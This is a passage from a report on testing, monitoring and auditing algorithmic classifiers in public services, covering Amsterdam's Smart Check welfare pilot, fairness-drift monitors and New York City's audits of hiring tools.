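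In other studies, human reviewers added bias. In *Disparate Interactions*, an online experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw a risk score were less accurate than the score alone, and the score raised their predictions more when the defendant was Black. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation to release someone without a cash payment. They did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk score.

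One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had more information than the participants in the online experiment. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's history, which gave them grounds for doubting a score, while the participants had only a short profile. But more information isn't enough to ensure good decisions. The Kentucky judges also knew more than the score, and they could use what they knew to correct it or to treat similar people differently.

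The results don't support relying on human review without testing it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The EU's duty of human oversight requires systems to be designed so that people can override them, but that doesn't ensure people will do so when a system is wrong. The agency can test its reviewers by mixing old claims with known answers into their work, some of them with a misleading score. It can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score, which makes it easier to measure how much they defer to it.

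### How many cases people can review

Each case referred to a reviewer leaves less time for the others. If five reviewers can each handle 20 claims a day and the system refers 120, the backlog grows by 20 claims a day. After 30 working days, 600 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait six working days. The reviewers can avoid the backlog by working faster, but they will probably miss more.

Suppose the agency refers 600 claims that contain 150 errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, or 120. The agency then widens the band to add 100 claims, which contain only 10 errors because the classifier is more certain about them. If the extra work lowers the correction rate to 70%, the reviewers correct 112 of the 160 errors, 8 fewer than before.

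Adding easy cases can also make reviewers less alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a target object in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching pictures isn't the same as reading claims, but the result is a reason not to send staff hundreds of cases in which the classifier is nearly always right.

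The agency should therefore set the width of the band by how many cases reviewers can handle carefully, and prioritize the cases where review is likely to prevent the most harm. If there are still too many cases, it can hire more reviewers or use the classifier for fewer decisions. Quietly letting the classifier decide the excess cases would deny human review to people who were supposed to have it.

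### Measuring what happens to referred cases

Accuracy on the automatic decisions can't show whether referral works. A March 2025 review, reported by Computer Weekly, found that Police Scotland collected no specific data to assess how well its face searches worked, so it couldn't know whether its checks were effective. The benefit agency needs a record of every referral, including the score, the model's provisional answer, the reviewer's decision and the dates. It also needs a reliable answer for a random sample of claims, for example from a second reviewer who sees neither the score nor the first decision.

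With those records, it could produce a table like this for one month:

| Referred claims | Salaried workers | Seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number referred | 400 | 100 |
| Share of the group's claims referred | 10% | 25% |
| Median wait | 4 days | 11 days |
| Claims that waited more than 20 days | 3% | 22% |
| Wrong provisional answers | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong answers that reviewers corrected | 70 | 10 |
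| Right answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones | 12 | 9 |
| Final errors | 42 | 24 |

For salaried workers, review cuts the error rate from 25% to 10.5%. For seasonal workers, it cuts the rate only from 25% to 24%, because reviewers introduce nearly as many mistakes as they correct. Seasonal workers are also more likely to be referred and wait almost three times as long. These differences would not be visible in the overall figures, which show total errors falling from 125 to 66.

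The agency should look at how reviewers handle seasonal claims before it refers any more of them. Reviewers may need payroll records or training in how seasonal contracts work. The agency should also count the errors in a sample of automatic decisions for each group and add them to the errors among referred claims, because a wrong decision harms the claimant whether a person or the classifier made it.

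## Running a live trial and monitoring the system

In a live trial, the classifier's mistakes affect real claimants, so someone must be able to stop the trial. Amsterdam ran such a trial in 2023 with Smart Check, its model for picking welfare applications to investigate. The trial is unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city shared its code with journalists, ran their tests on applicants' records and sent back the totals.

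### What Amsterdam built

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the first screening so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. The city hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

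Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and set the decision threshold at 0.56.

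The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It decided against using the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, arguing that this measured the model's efficiency but not its effect on vulnerable groups.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

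| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged wrongly, among all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Flagged wrongly, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

The last two rows, calculated from the others, show that the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, both when their applications were faulty and when they were sound. On the city's own measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

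The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To repair the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose past investigators found errors in 400 of 1,000 Western cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Western ones. In a standard version of the method, each faulty Western case and each sound non-Western case counts as 1.25 cases, and every other case counts as 0.83. Both groups then have a weighted total of 500 faulty cases per 1,000, so features that reveal nationality are less useful for predicting errors. Unlike group-specific thresholds, this method doesn't require the agency to know an applicant's nationality when it makes a decision.

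After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the gap was wider after reweighting.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap in mistakes among flagged applicants grew. It calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but the earlier example showed that a better classifier can avoid it. With the base rates in the table, a model that caught 90% of faulty applications and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones in both groups would cut the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to zero, the gap in flag rates from 18 to 10, and the gap in mistakes among flagged applicants from 6 to 4. Reweighting is unlikely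 to achieve this because it gives the model no new information about any applicant.

### The pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. A flag led to a three-step human review rather than an automatic refusal, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register. One employee checked whether the flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

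The city's criteria for the pilot were that the model treat applicants without bias and do better than caseworkers. The journalists reported that it failed on both. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the model was meant to reduce them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

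The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, published a milder account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is stronger on what the model did because they worked from the pilot's own counts for each group. The pilot's design makes it harder to tell whether the model did better than the caseworkers.

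In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. His staff wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but they couldn't assure him that it didn't discriminate. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping Smart Check was reasonable even if the evidence of bias was weak, because the model was meant to reduce investigations and had increased them. The Algorithm Register lists it as out of use, but the entry still includes claims from before the pilot that the model picks applications better than staff and treats nearly all groups more equally.

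### Why the results changed

The increase in investigations probably comes from the mismatch described earlier, between training data with over 50% positive cases and a real population of which caseworkers flagged about 7%. If the scores were well calibrated for data with 50% positives, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in that data. Among new applicants, with 7% positives, the odds would be 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, a risk of about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk of 56% or more, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

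This calculation is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share with real errors, and because the two populations also differed in other ways. Still, it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The first test could have hidden the problem, since its base rates of 47% and 60% resemble those of the training data.

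The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily arise when the true rates are equal. If the rates of wrong flags were higher, the same 22% would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

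The repair may also have overcorrected. Its weights came from old investigations, and a correction that is right for a large gap in old data is too strong if the gap among new applicants is small. A third possibility is that staff changed how they judged the flagged cases. The pilot counted a case as a false positive if staff decided it didn't need investigating, so a change in their standards could alter the measured bias even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

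Nobody can easily separate these causes now. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model didn't quite match those in its own bias report.

### The comparison that the pilot lost

Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. The city could therefore compare the two only by using data from earlier months, when the applicants may have been different. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but this may refer to the checks that followed a flag.

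The comparison mattered because Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, and its own analysis had found their screening biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the return "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. The city could stop the model based on the trial's results, but nobody had set a limit that the caseworkers had to meet.

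The benefit agency can keep the comparison by running its trial in two stages. In the first, the model scores new claims while staff decide as usual without seeing the scores. This puts no claimant at risk and exposes a bad threshold within days, for example if staff flag 7 of every 100 claims and the model would flag 30.

In the second stage, the agency assigns each new claim at random to the model or to a caseworker. Investigators receive the flagged claims without knowing whether the model or a caseworker flagged them. They also check a random sample of unflagged claims from both, because otherwise the agency learns nothing about the claims that should have been flagged but weren't.

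This takes more claims than a short pilot usually provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of investigations that find an error, the agency needs about 390 investigations on each side. If both sides flag 7% of claims, each needs about 5,600 claims. Amsterdam's whole pilot had fewer than 1,600. An agency that can't wait for that many claims can still run a short trial to catch gross failures, but it shouldn't treat the result as proof that the model is better.

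Before the second stage starts, the agency also has to write down what will end it, in terms more specific than "without bias". For example, the agency might end the trial if the model flags more than 10% of claims in any two-week period, or if the whole 95% interval for the gap in wrong flags lies above 5 points.

### The objection that no test could answer

In late 2021, Amsterdam city staff presented the plan to the city's Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first test, the council advised the city to stop, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected to particular variables, such as year of birth, and to the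 lack of democratic control.

The city removed variables that the council considered discriminatory, but carried on with the pilot. Its research platform describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, but although the council influenced the choice of variables, the city did not follow its main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved it because its members feared another scandal. They had reason to, since the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

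Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting a bias against migrants could leave one against migrant women, and correcting that could leave one against migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city may use records of past behaviour to judge what people will do next. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

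Whether screening is proportionate depends partly on how many errors it finds and how many people it troubles, and a pilot can measure both. De Zwart's worry about ever smaller groups is statistically sound, but it applies equally to caseworkers, as Berkers noted. No pilot can settle whether a government should score welfare applicants at all, because someone who opposes scoring them would object even to a perfectly fair score.

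Safeguards may not change many people's minds about such systems. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in these systems and did not change their basic rejection of them. Elected representatives should therefore decide whether to use such a system before any trial. In Amsterdam, city councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

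### What to track after the trial

A classifier's fairness can change after its trial even if nobody alters the system, so one that passes can still become unfair later. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, found that the shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 over five years. It found no record of retraining or any other deliberate intervention.

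Shortlisting rates fell overall during the same period, which can narrow the gap between the sexes without changing their relative chances. Suppose the system first shortlisted 20% of one sex and 13.5% of the other, and later 4% and 2.7%. The gap falls from 6.5 points to 1.3, but the impact ratio stays at 0.675. A monitor should therefore record each group's rate as well as the gap.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications and found that accuracy and drift get much more attention and have more mature monitoring tools than fairness and other aspects of responsible use. They distinguish several kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when more seasonal workers apply. In concept drift, the correct classification for the same inputs changes, for example when a new rule makes a previously sound claim faulty.

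For the benefit agency, a monitoring plan could cover the following, separately for each group:

| What to track | When the agency knows it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields and unusual inputs | Same day | A new form, a broken data feed or a change in who applies |
| Scores and flag rates | Same day | A bad threshold or a growing parity gap |
| Referrals, waiting times and overrides | Within days | Overloaded reviewers |
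| Mistakes among flagged claims | Weeks or months | Falling precision |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged claims | Months | Missed cases |
| Successful appeals | Months or years | Harm that the other checks overlooked |

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The signals available soonest are the least informative about harm. Naveed and colleagues note that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so teams track changes in the inputs and predictions instead. This works for some kinds of drift, but if a new benefit rule doubles the number of faulty claims, the inputs and flags may look the same as before.

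Late outcomes can also mislead, because the cases that close first aren't typical. Suppose the model flags 100 claims in June, 50 of them faulty. Investigators close 40 of the 50 sound claims within a month, but only 20 of the 50 faulty ones, which take longer to document. After a month, precision appears to be 20 / 60 = 33%, although it is really 50%. If seasonal workers' claims take longer, the comparison between groups will be wrong too. The agency can avoid this by comparing groups and months at the same point, such as 90 days after the flag, and by reporting how many cases are still open.

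Faults in unflagged claims may never be discovered unless someone checks. If 5% of these claims are faulty, checking 200 at random estimates that share with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is enough to notice if the share doubles to 10%, but not if it rises by a fifth to 6%.

### Small samples and repeated checks

Small groups make the measured rates noisy in every month of monitoring, just as they do in a release test. If 30% of both salaried and seasonal workers deserve a flag, and the agency sees 400 claims a month from salaried workers and 50 from seasonal workers, the measured gap in flag rates will exceed 13 percentage points about one month in 20 by chance. The agency can combine several months of data for small groups, but it will then detect changes later.

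Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year and a 95% chance in five years, if the months are independent. An agency that tests ten measures monthly will get about six false alarms a year. Staff who repeatedly investigate false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees a monitor can give. A pointwise guarantee limits the chance of error at each moment, so a monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A uniform guarantee limits the chance of any error during the whole run, but it needs wider intervals. For five years of monthly tests, a simple way to get it is to divide the 5% error rate by 60, the number of tests, which makes each interval about 70% wider.

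*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors of both kinds. The monitors update an estimate of demographic parity or another fairness measure, along with its error bound, after every decision. The guarantees depend on the assumption that the system follows a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because no monitor can predict long-run fairness if the system may change in any way at any time.

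### A cumulative-sum monitor

A monitor that judges each month separately can miss a small gap that persists. A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead. If g is the gap in the current window, the new sum is

S = max(0, previous S + g − 0.11),

and an alarm goes off when S is above 0.10. The tolerance of 0.11 consists of a limit of 0.10 and a slack of 0.01, which stops trivial excesses from adding up. These are the sums for two steady gaps:

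| Window | Gap of 0.13 | Gap of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 (alarm) |
| 4 | 0.08 | |
| 5 | 0.10 | |
| 6 | 0.12 (alarm) | |

A sum of exactly 0.10 doesn't trigger the alarm, so the smaller gap triggers it in the sixth window and the larger one in the third. A steady gap of 0.11 or less never triggers it. A single month with a gap of 0.20 raises the sum to 0.09, and two months at 0.05 bring it back to zero.

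The agency can choose the alarm level by counting how many people would be flagged beyond the tolerance before the alarm goes off. If the more heavily flagged group has 400 claimants in each window, a sum of 0.10 equals 40 such flags. With a gap of 0.13, there are 48 before the alarm goes off, and with a gap of 0.16 there are 60. An agency that finds 40 too many should lower the alarm level or the tolerance, though either change will cause more false alarms.

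The number of false alarms depends heavily on group size. Suppose the true flag rates are 30% and 38%, a gap of 0.08, which is within the limit. If each monthly window has 400 people in the first group and 50 in the second, random variation will set off the alarm about once every 18 months. With 400 people in each group, it will almost never do so.

The formula also doesn't show which group is worse off. In Amsterdam, the bias changed direction, and a monitor that used only the size of the gap could have missed the reversal. The agency should keep two sums, one for each direction, and set off an alarm if either gets too high.

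In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Nithin Narla used the tolerance and alarm level above to monitor the 21 repaired models from the study of group-specific thresholds. Each simulation started with a model's gap after the repair and moved it steadily 60% of the way back to its value before the repair. For one law school model, the gap went from about 1 point to 20.

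The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment because the repair had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the shift. The other seven never triggered an alarm. One of these reached a gap of about 0.13, but the simulation ended before the excess had accumulated enough to trigger one.

This shows that the monitor can distinguish a repair that never worked from one that stopped working. It is weak evidence of how often either happens, since Narla fixed the size of each shift in advance and observed no real drift. All five models that the monitor flagged during the shift used the same law school data. The simulated gaps also moved in a straight line, while real monthly gaps fluctuate. The limit of 0.10 is a convention among researchers, so an agency has to justify its own limit.

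Narla also describes a commercial alternative, Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which does run on live data. It recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window and sends an alert if the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. Clarify accounts for sample size, unlike the simple CUSUM, but it checks each window separately and can miss a small, lasting gap.

### Monitors that need no outcomes

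Some newer monitors detect inconsistent decisions without waiting for investigations. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called Clemont that stores every past case and its result. For each new case, it searches for similar past cases that received a different result. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a person. The same search checks both robustness, which means that slightly altering an input shouldn't change the result, and individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike.

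Models trained to resist attacks caused more than 75% fewer alarms than ordinary models on two standard image datasets, but only about 8% fewer on a third, CIFAR-100. Even robust models therefore gave inconsistent answers that a monitor could catch. The checks took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision.

The benefit agency would need to define "similar" for the tool, and that choice determines what the tool finds. Any threshold puts some nearly identical claims on opposite sides, so many alarms will be borderline cases. The tool can't identify which of two answers is wrong. It would also miss a model that treated all seasonal workers equally badly, because similar people would still get the same result. And it has to keep detailed records of past claimants, which creates a privacy risk.

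*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes another approach, in which an auditor sends cases to a deployed classifier one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether it meets a fairness limit. In the study, the cases came from a fixed pool. Repeating the test with the same pool is a good way to detect that a supplier has changed the model, but it can't show whether the claimants have changed.

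### Systems that correct decisions automatically

A monitor can also change decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a program that sits between the classifier and the people it classifies and occasionally reverses a decision at random. The further the running record is from its target, the more likely a reversal becomes.

In one version, the target for the share of positive decisions is 50% and the chance of a reversal is 4 × (share − 0.5)². If the share so far is 60%, the program reverses the next positive decision with 4% probability. At 70%, the probability is 16%. The program leaves negative decisions unchanged because they already move the share toward 50%. Earlier programs of this kind reversed nothing until the record reached the limit, then reversed every decision that would have broken the limit.

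The researchers extended the method to gaps between two groups and tested it on the COMPAS, Adult and German Credit datasets. After 500 people, the new program's average parity gap was 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 and 7.2 for two earlier programs. The new program reversed about 25 decisions, roughly as many as the first earlier program, while the second reversed only six.

The benefit agency should be very reluctant to use this method. Each reversal would either send investigators to someone whose claim looked sound or let a suspicious claim through, because of how the system had treated other people. The agency could hardly give the claimant an explanation that made sense of their own case. The method also needs a settling-in period. After four decisions, the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the system cannot meet a target of 60% to 70%. If the classifier changes during use,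 the method's guarantees weaken.

The tests of Narla's CUSUM, Clemont, the sequential audit and the energy shield show that the calculations work on simulations and stored data, but none used a live stream of decisions about people. No one yet knows how many real problems such monitors would catch in an agency, or how many false alarms staff would tolerate.

### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if a named person has to respond to it by a deadline. The agency should also decide in advance what happens if that person does nothing. If the system keeps running by default, a faulty one can stay in use because a busy manager didn't answer an email.

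| Alarm | Who responds | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Engineer on duty | Same day | Affected claims go to staff |
| Cumulative sum above its limit | Head of the benefit service, with a reviewer from outside the project | Five working days | The model stops flagging claims |
| Evidence of serious harm | Any manager on a published list | Immediately | The model stops flagging claims |

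The person who responds should first check whether the data are complete, how many people the figures cover and whether there was a change shortly before the alarm, such as a new form, a supplier's update or a different threshold. If the gap is real, they can restrict the model to uses that still meet the limits, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. They should record their reasons even if they decide the alarm was false, because repeated alarms about the same group may indicate a real problem even if each one seemed false.

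The project team shouldn't make this decision alone. In Amsterdam, the people who had built and managed Smart Check wanted to continue, but the politician publicly responsible for it decided to stop. His fear of criticism helped protect applicants, but the same fear could just as easily lead an official to hide a problem. An independent reviewer and a published limit make problems harder to hide.

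### How to roll back

To restore an earlier version, the agency needs the old model, its threshold, its data-processing code and a record of its training data. A model built for last year's form may fail on this year's, so engineers should test the old version on recent claims every few months and practise switching to it. If a change in who applies caused the alarm, the old version may be just as unfair as the new one, and only having people decide the claims will help.

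Staff can take over only if there are enough of them to prevent a backlog. The agency can keep some trained staff in reserve or bring in help from other offices. For a short period, it can also pay simple claims immediately and check a random sample later, which protects claimants from delay but leads to some overpayments.

The fallback has to meet the same limits as the model. The agency should keep measuring flag rates, mistakes and waiting times by group while staff are in charge, using the same random samples. Otherwise, like Amsterdam, it will have a process it knows is biased and no plan for improving it.

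After switching off the model, the agency still has to help the people it harmed. It has to find every claim that the faulty version handled since the gap began, which with a CUSUM can be several months before the alarm. It should start with claimants who lost money or are still under investigation, give each case to someone who can't see the old score, and pay what it owes without waiting for an appeal. It also needs to check a sample of the claims that the model cleared. To do any of this, it must have stored the model version, the score and the threshold with every decision from the first day of the trial.

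## Auditing by outsiders

An agency that stores the model version, score and threshold with every decision can let an outside auditor check those decisions. Staff may overlook problems in a system they built or bought, and claimants have little reason to trust figures from the team that runs it. An outside audit can help if the auditor sees the right evidence and someone acts on the results. New York City has required outside audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers and state officials have examined how well the rule works.

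### The steps of an audit

A complete audit has seven steps:

1. Scope: the auditor writes down which system, decisions, groups and dates the audit covers. An audit of the model alone will miss what staff do with its scores.
2. Access: the organisation agrees to what the auditor may see and test, and the auditor records every refusal.
3. Data: the auditor draws the sample, or at least checks that nobody has left out inconvenient cases, and counts the people whose group is unknown.
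4. Measures: the auditor chooses the rates to compare and the limits on them before seeing any results.
5. Report: the auditor publishes each group's rates, with the number of people behind them.
6. Correction: the organisation commits to specific changes by a certain date, or explains why it won't make them.
7. Follow-up: the auditor repeats the measurements on new cases. A court settlement can force this step, as one did for Meta's advertising system.

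New York's law sets rules for scope, data, measures and reporting, though some are loose. It doesn't specify what access an auditor must have or require an employer to correct anything.

### What each kind of access can show

| What the auditor has | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for test cases | Whether changing one detail about a person changes the answer | How often this happens to real people |
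| Records of real decisions | Selection rates by group and role, delays and overrides; error rates, if the true outcomes are known | Why a gap exists; who never got into the records |
| The model, its code and its training data | The target, the inputs, the source of a gap and the most damaging alterations | How staff use the scores |
| Staff, contracts and procedures | Who chose the objective and the threshold, and who can stop the system | The size of the effect on people |

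Auditors can find a large gap in accuracy from outputs alone, as researchers did when they tested commercial face-analysis products on photographs they had chosen. But the researchers in the health-care study needed medical records as well as scores to show how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score. When testing robustness, an auditor who sees only outputs has to look for damaging alterations to the input by trial and error, while one who has the model's parameters can calculate them.

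Vendors often refuse to share a model because it is a trade secret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, suggest that future laws could require vendors to let auditors run any test through a remote connection without seeing the model's parameters. A firm may give auditors different results than it gives ordinary users, so auditors should compare test results with records of real decisions.

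### New York City's yearly impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in New York City. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

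The auditor calculates an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The usual warning threshold of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a lower ratio of selection rates as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The threshold is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If another employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, although it selected 900 fewer women than men.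 Investigators therefore also check whether a difference is statistically significant.

Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although using it may break other discrimination laws.

The yearly ratio also leaves out most of what a release test should cover. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 while choosing many unsuitable people. It doesn't measure robustness either, so if an applicant could double their score by adding a few keywords to a CV, the auditor would not have to report it. Age and disability are outside the law's scope, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

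A ratio calculated at the median score can be equal even when there is a gap at the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### Why a missing report doesn't prove a breach

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would. The search and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

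These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions to count, even if another employer using the same software decided otherwise. Others may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of a public employment agency, therefore goes too far when it describes all 391 employers as covered by the law. Of the 26 that answered the survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

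The sample also came mostly from employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Some employers hide results. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed its report, which had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a financial reason to withhold results, since the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

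The published results are therefore probably better than the hidden ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but some auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. This is only their impression, but they see results that the public doesn't.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the earlier study counted individual ratios, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8,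 about half of the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

Many of the ratios are hard to interpret because auditors didn't know everyone's race or sex. This was a problem in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. If s of n known members of a group were selected and x people are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

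s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, the highest rate for any group was 55%, and another 50 applicants didn't give their race. The published ratio of the two rates would be 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91. If all 50 applicants who didn't give their race were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.333 / 0.55 = 0.61. If they were all Black and it selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest rate.

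Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The second number is more realistic, but still large enough to make a ratio of 0.85 weak evidence that a tool treats groups alike.

The choice of data causes other problems. The law allows test data if an employer has too few real applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives similar results for every group whatever the tool does. The law also allows an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for tools from the vendor HireVue. An applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that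 company.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, whose accounts help explain these faults. The law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and non-disclosure agreements kept some auditors from getting it. Auditors sometimes guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the law prohibits this. One client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split. One auditor said that the city's guidance on sampling was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

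### What the state found when it checked the city

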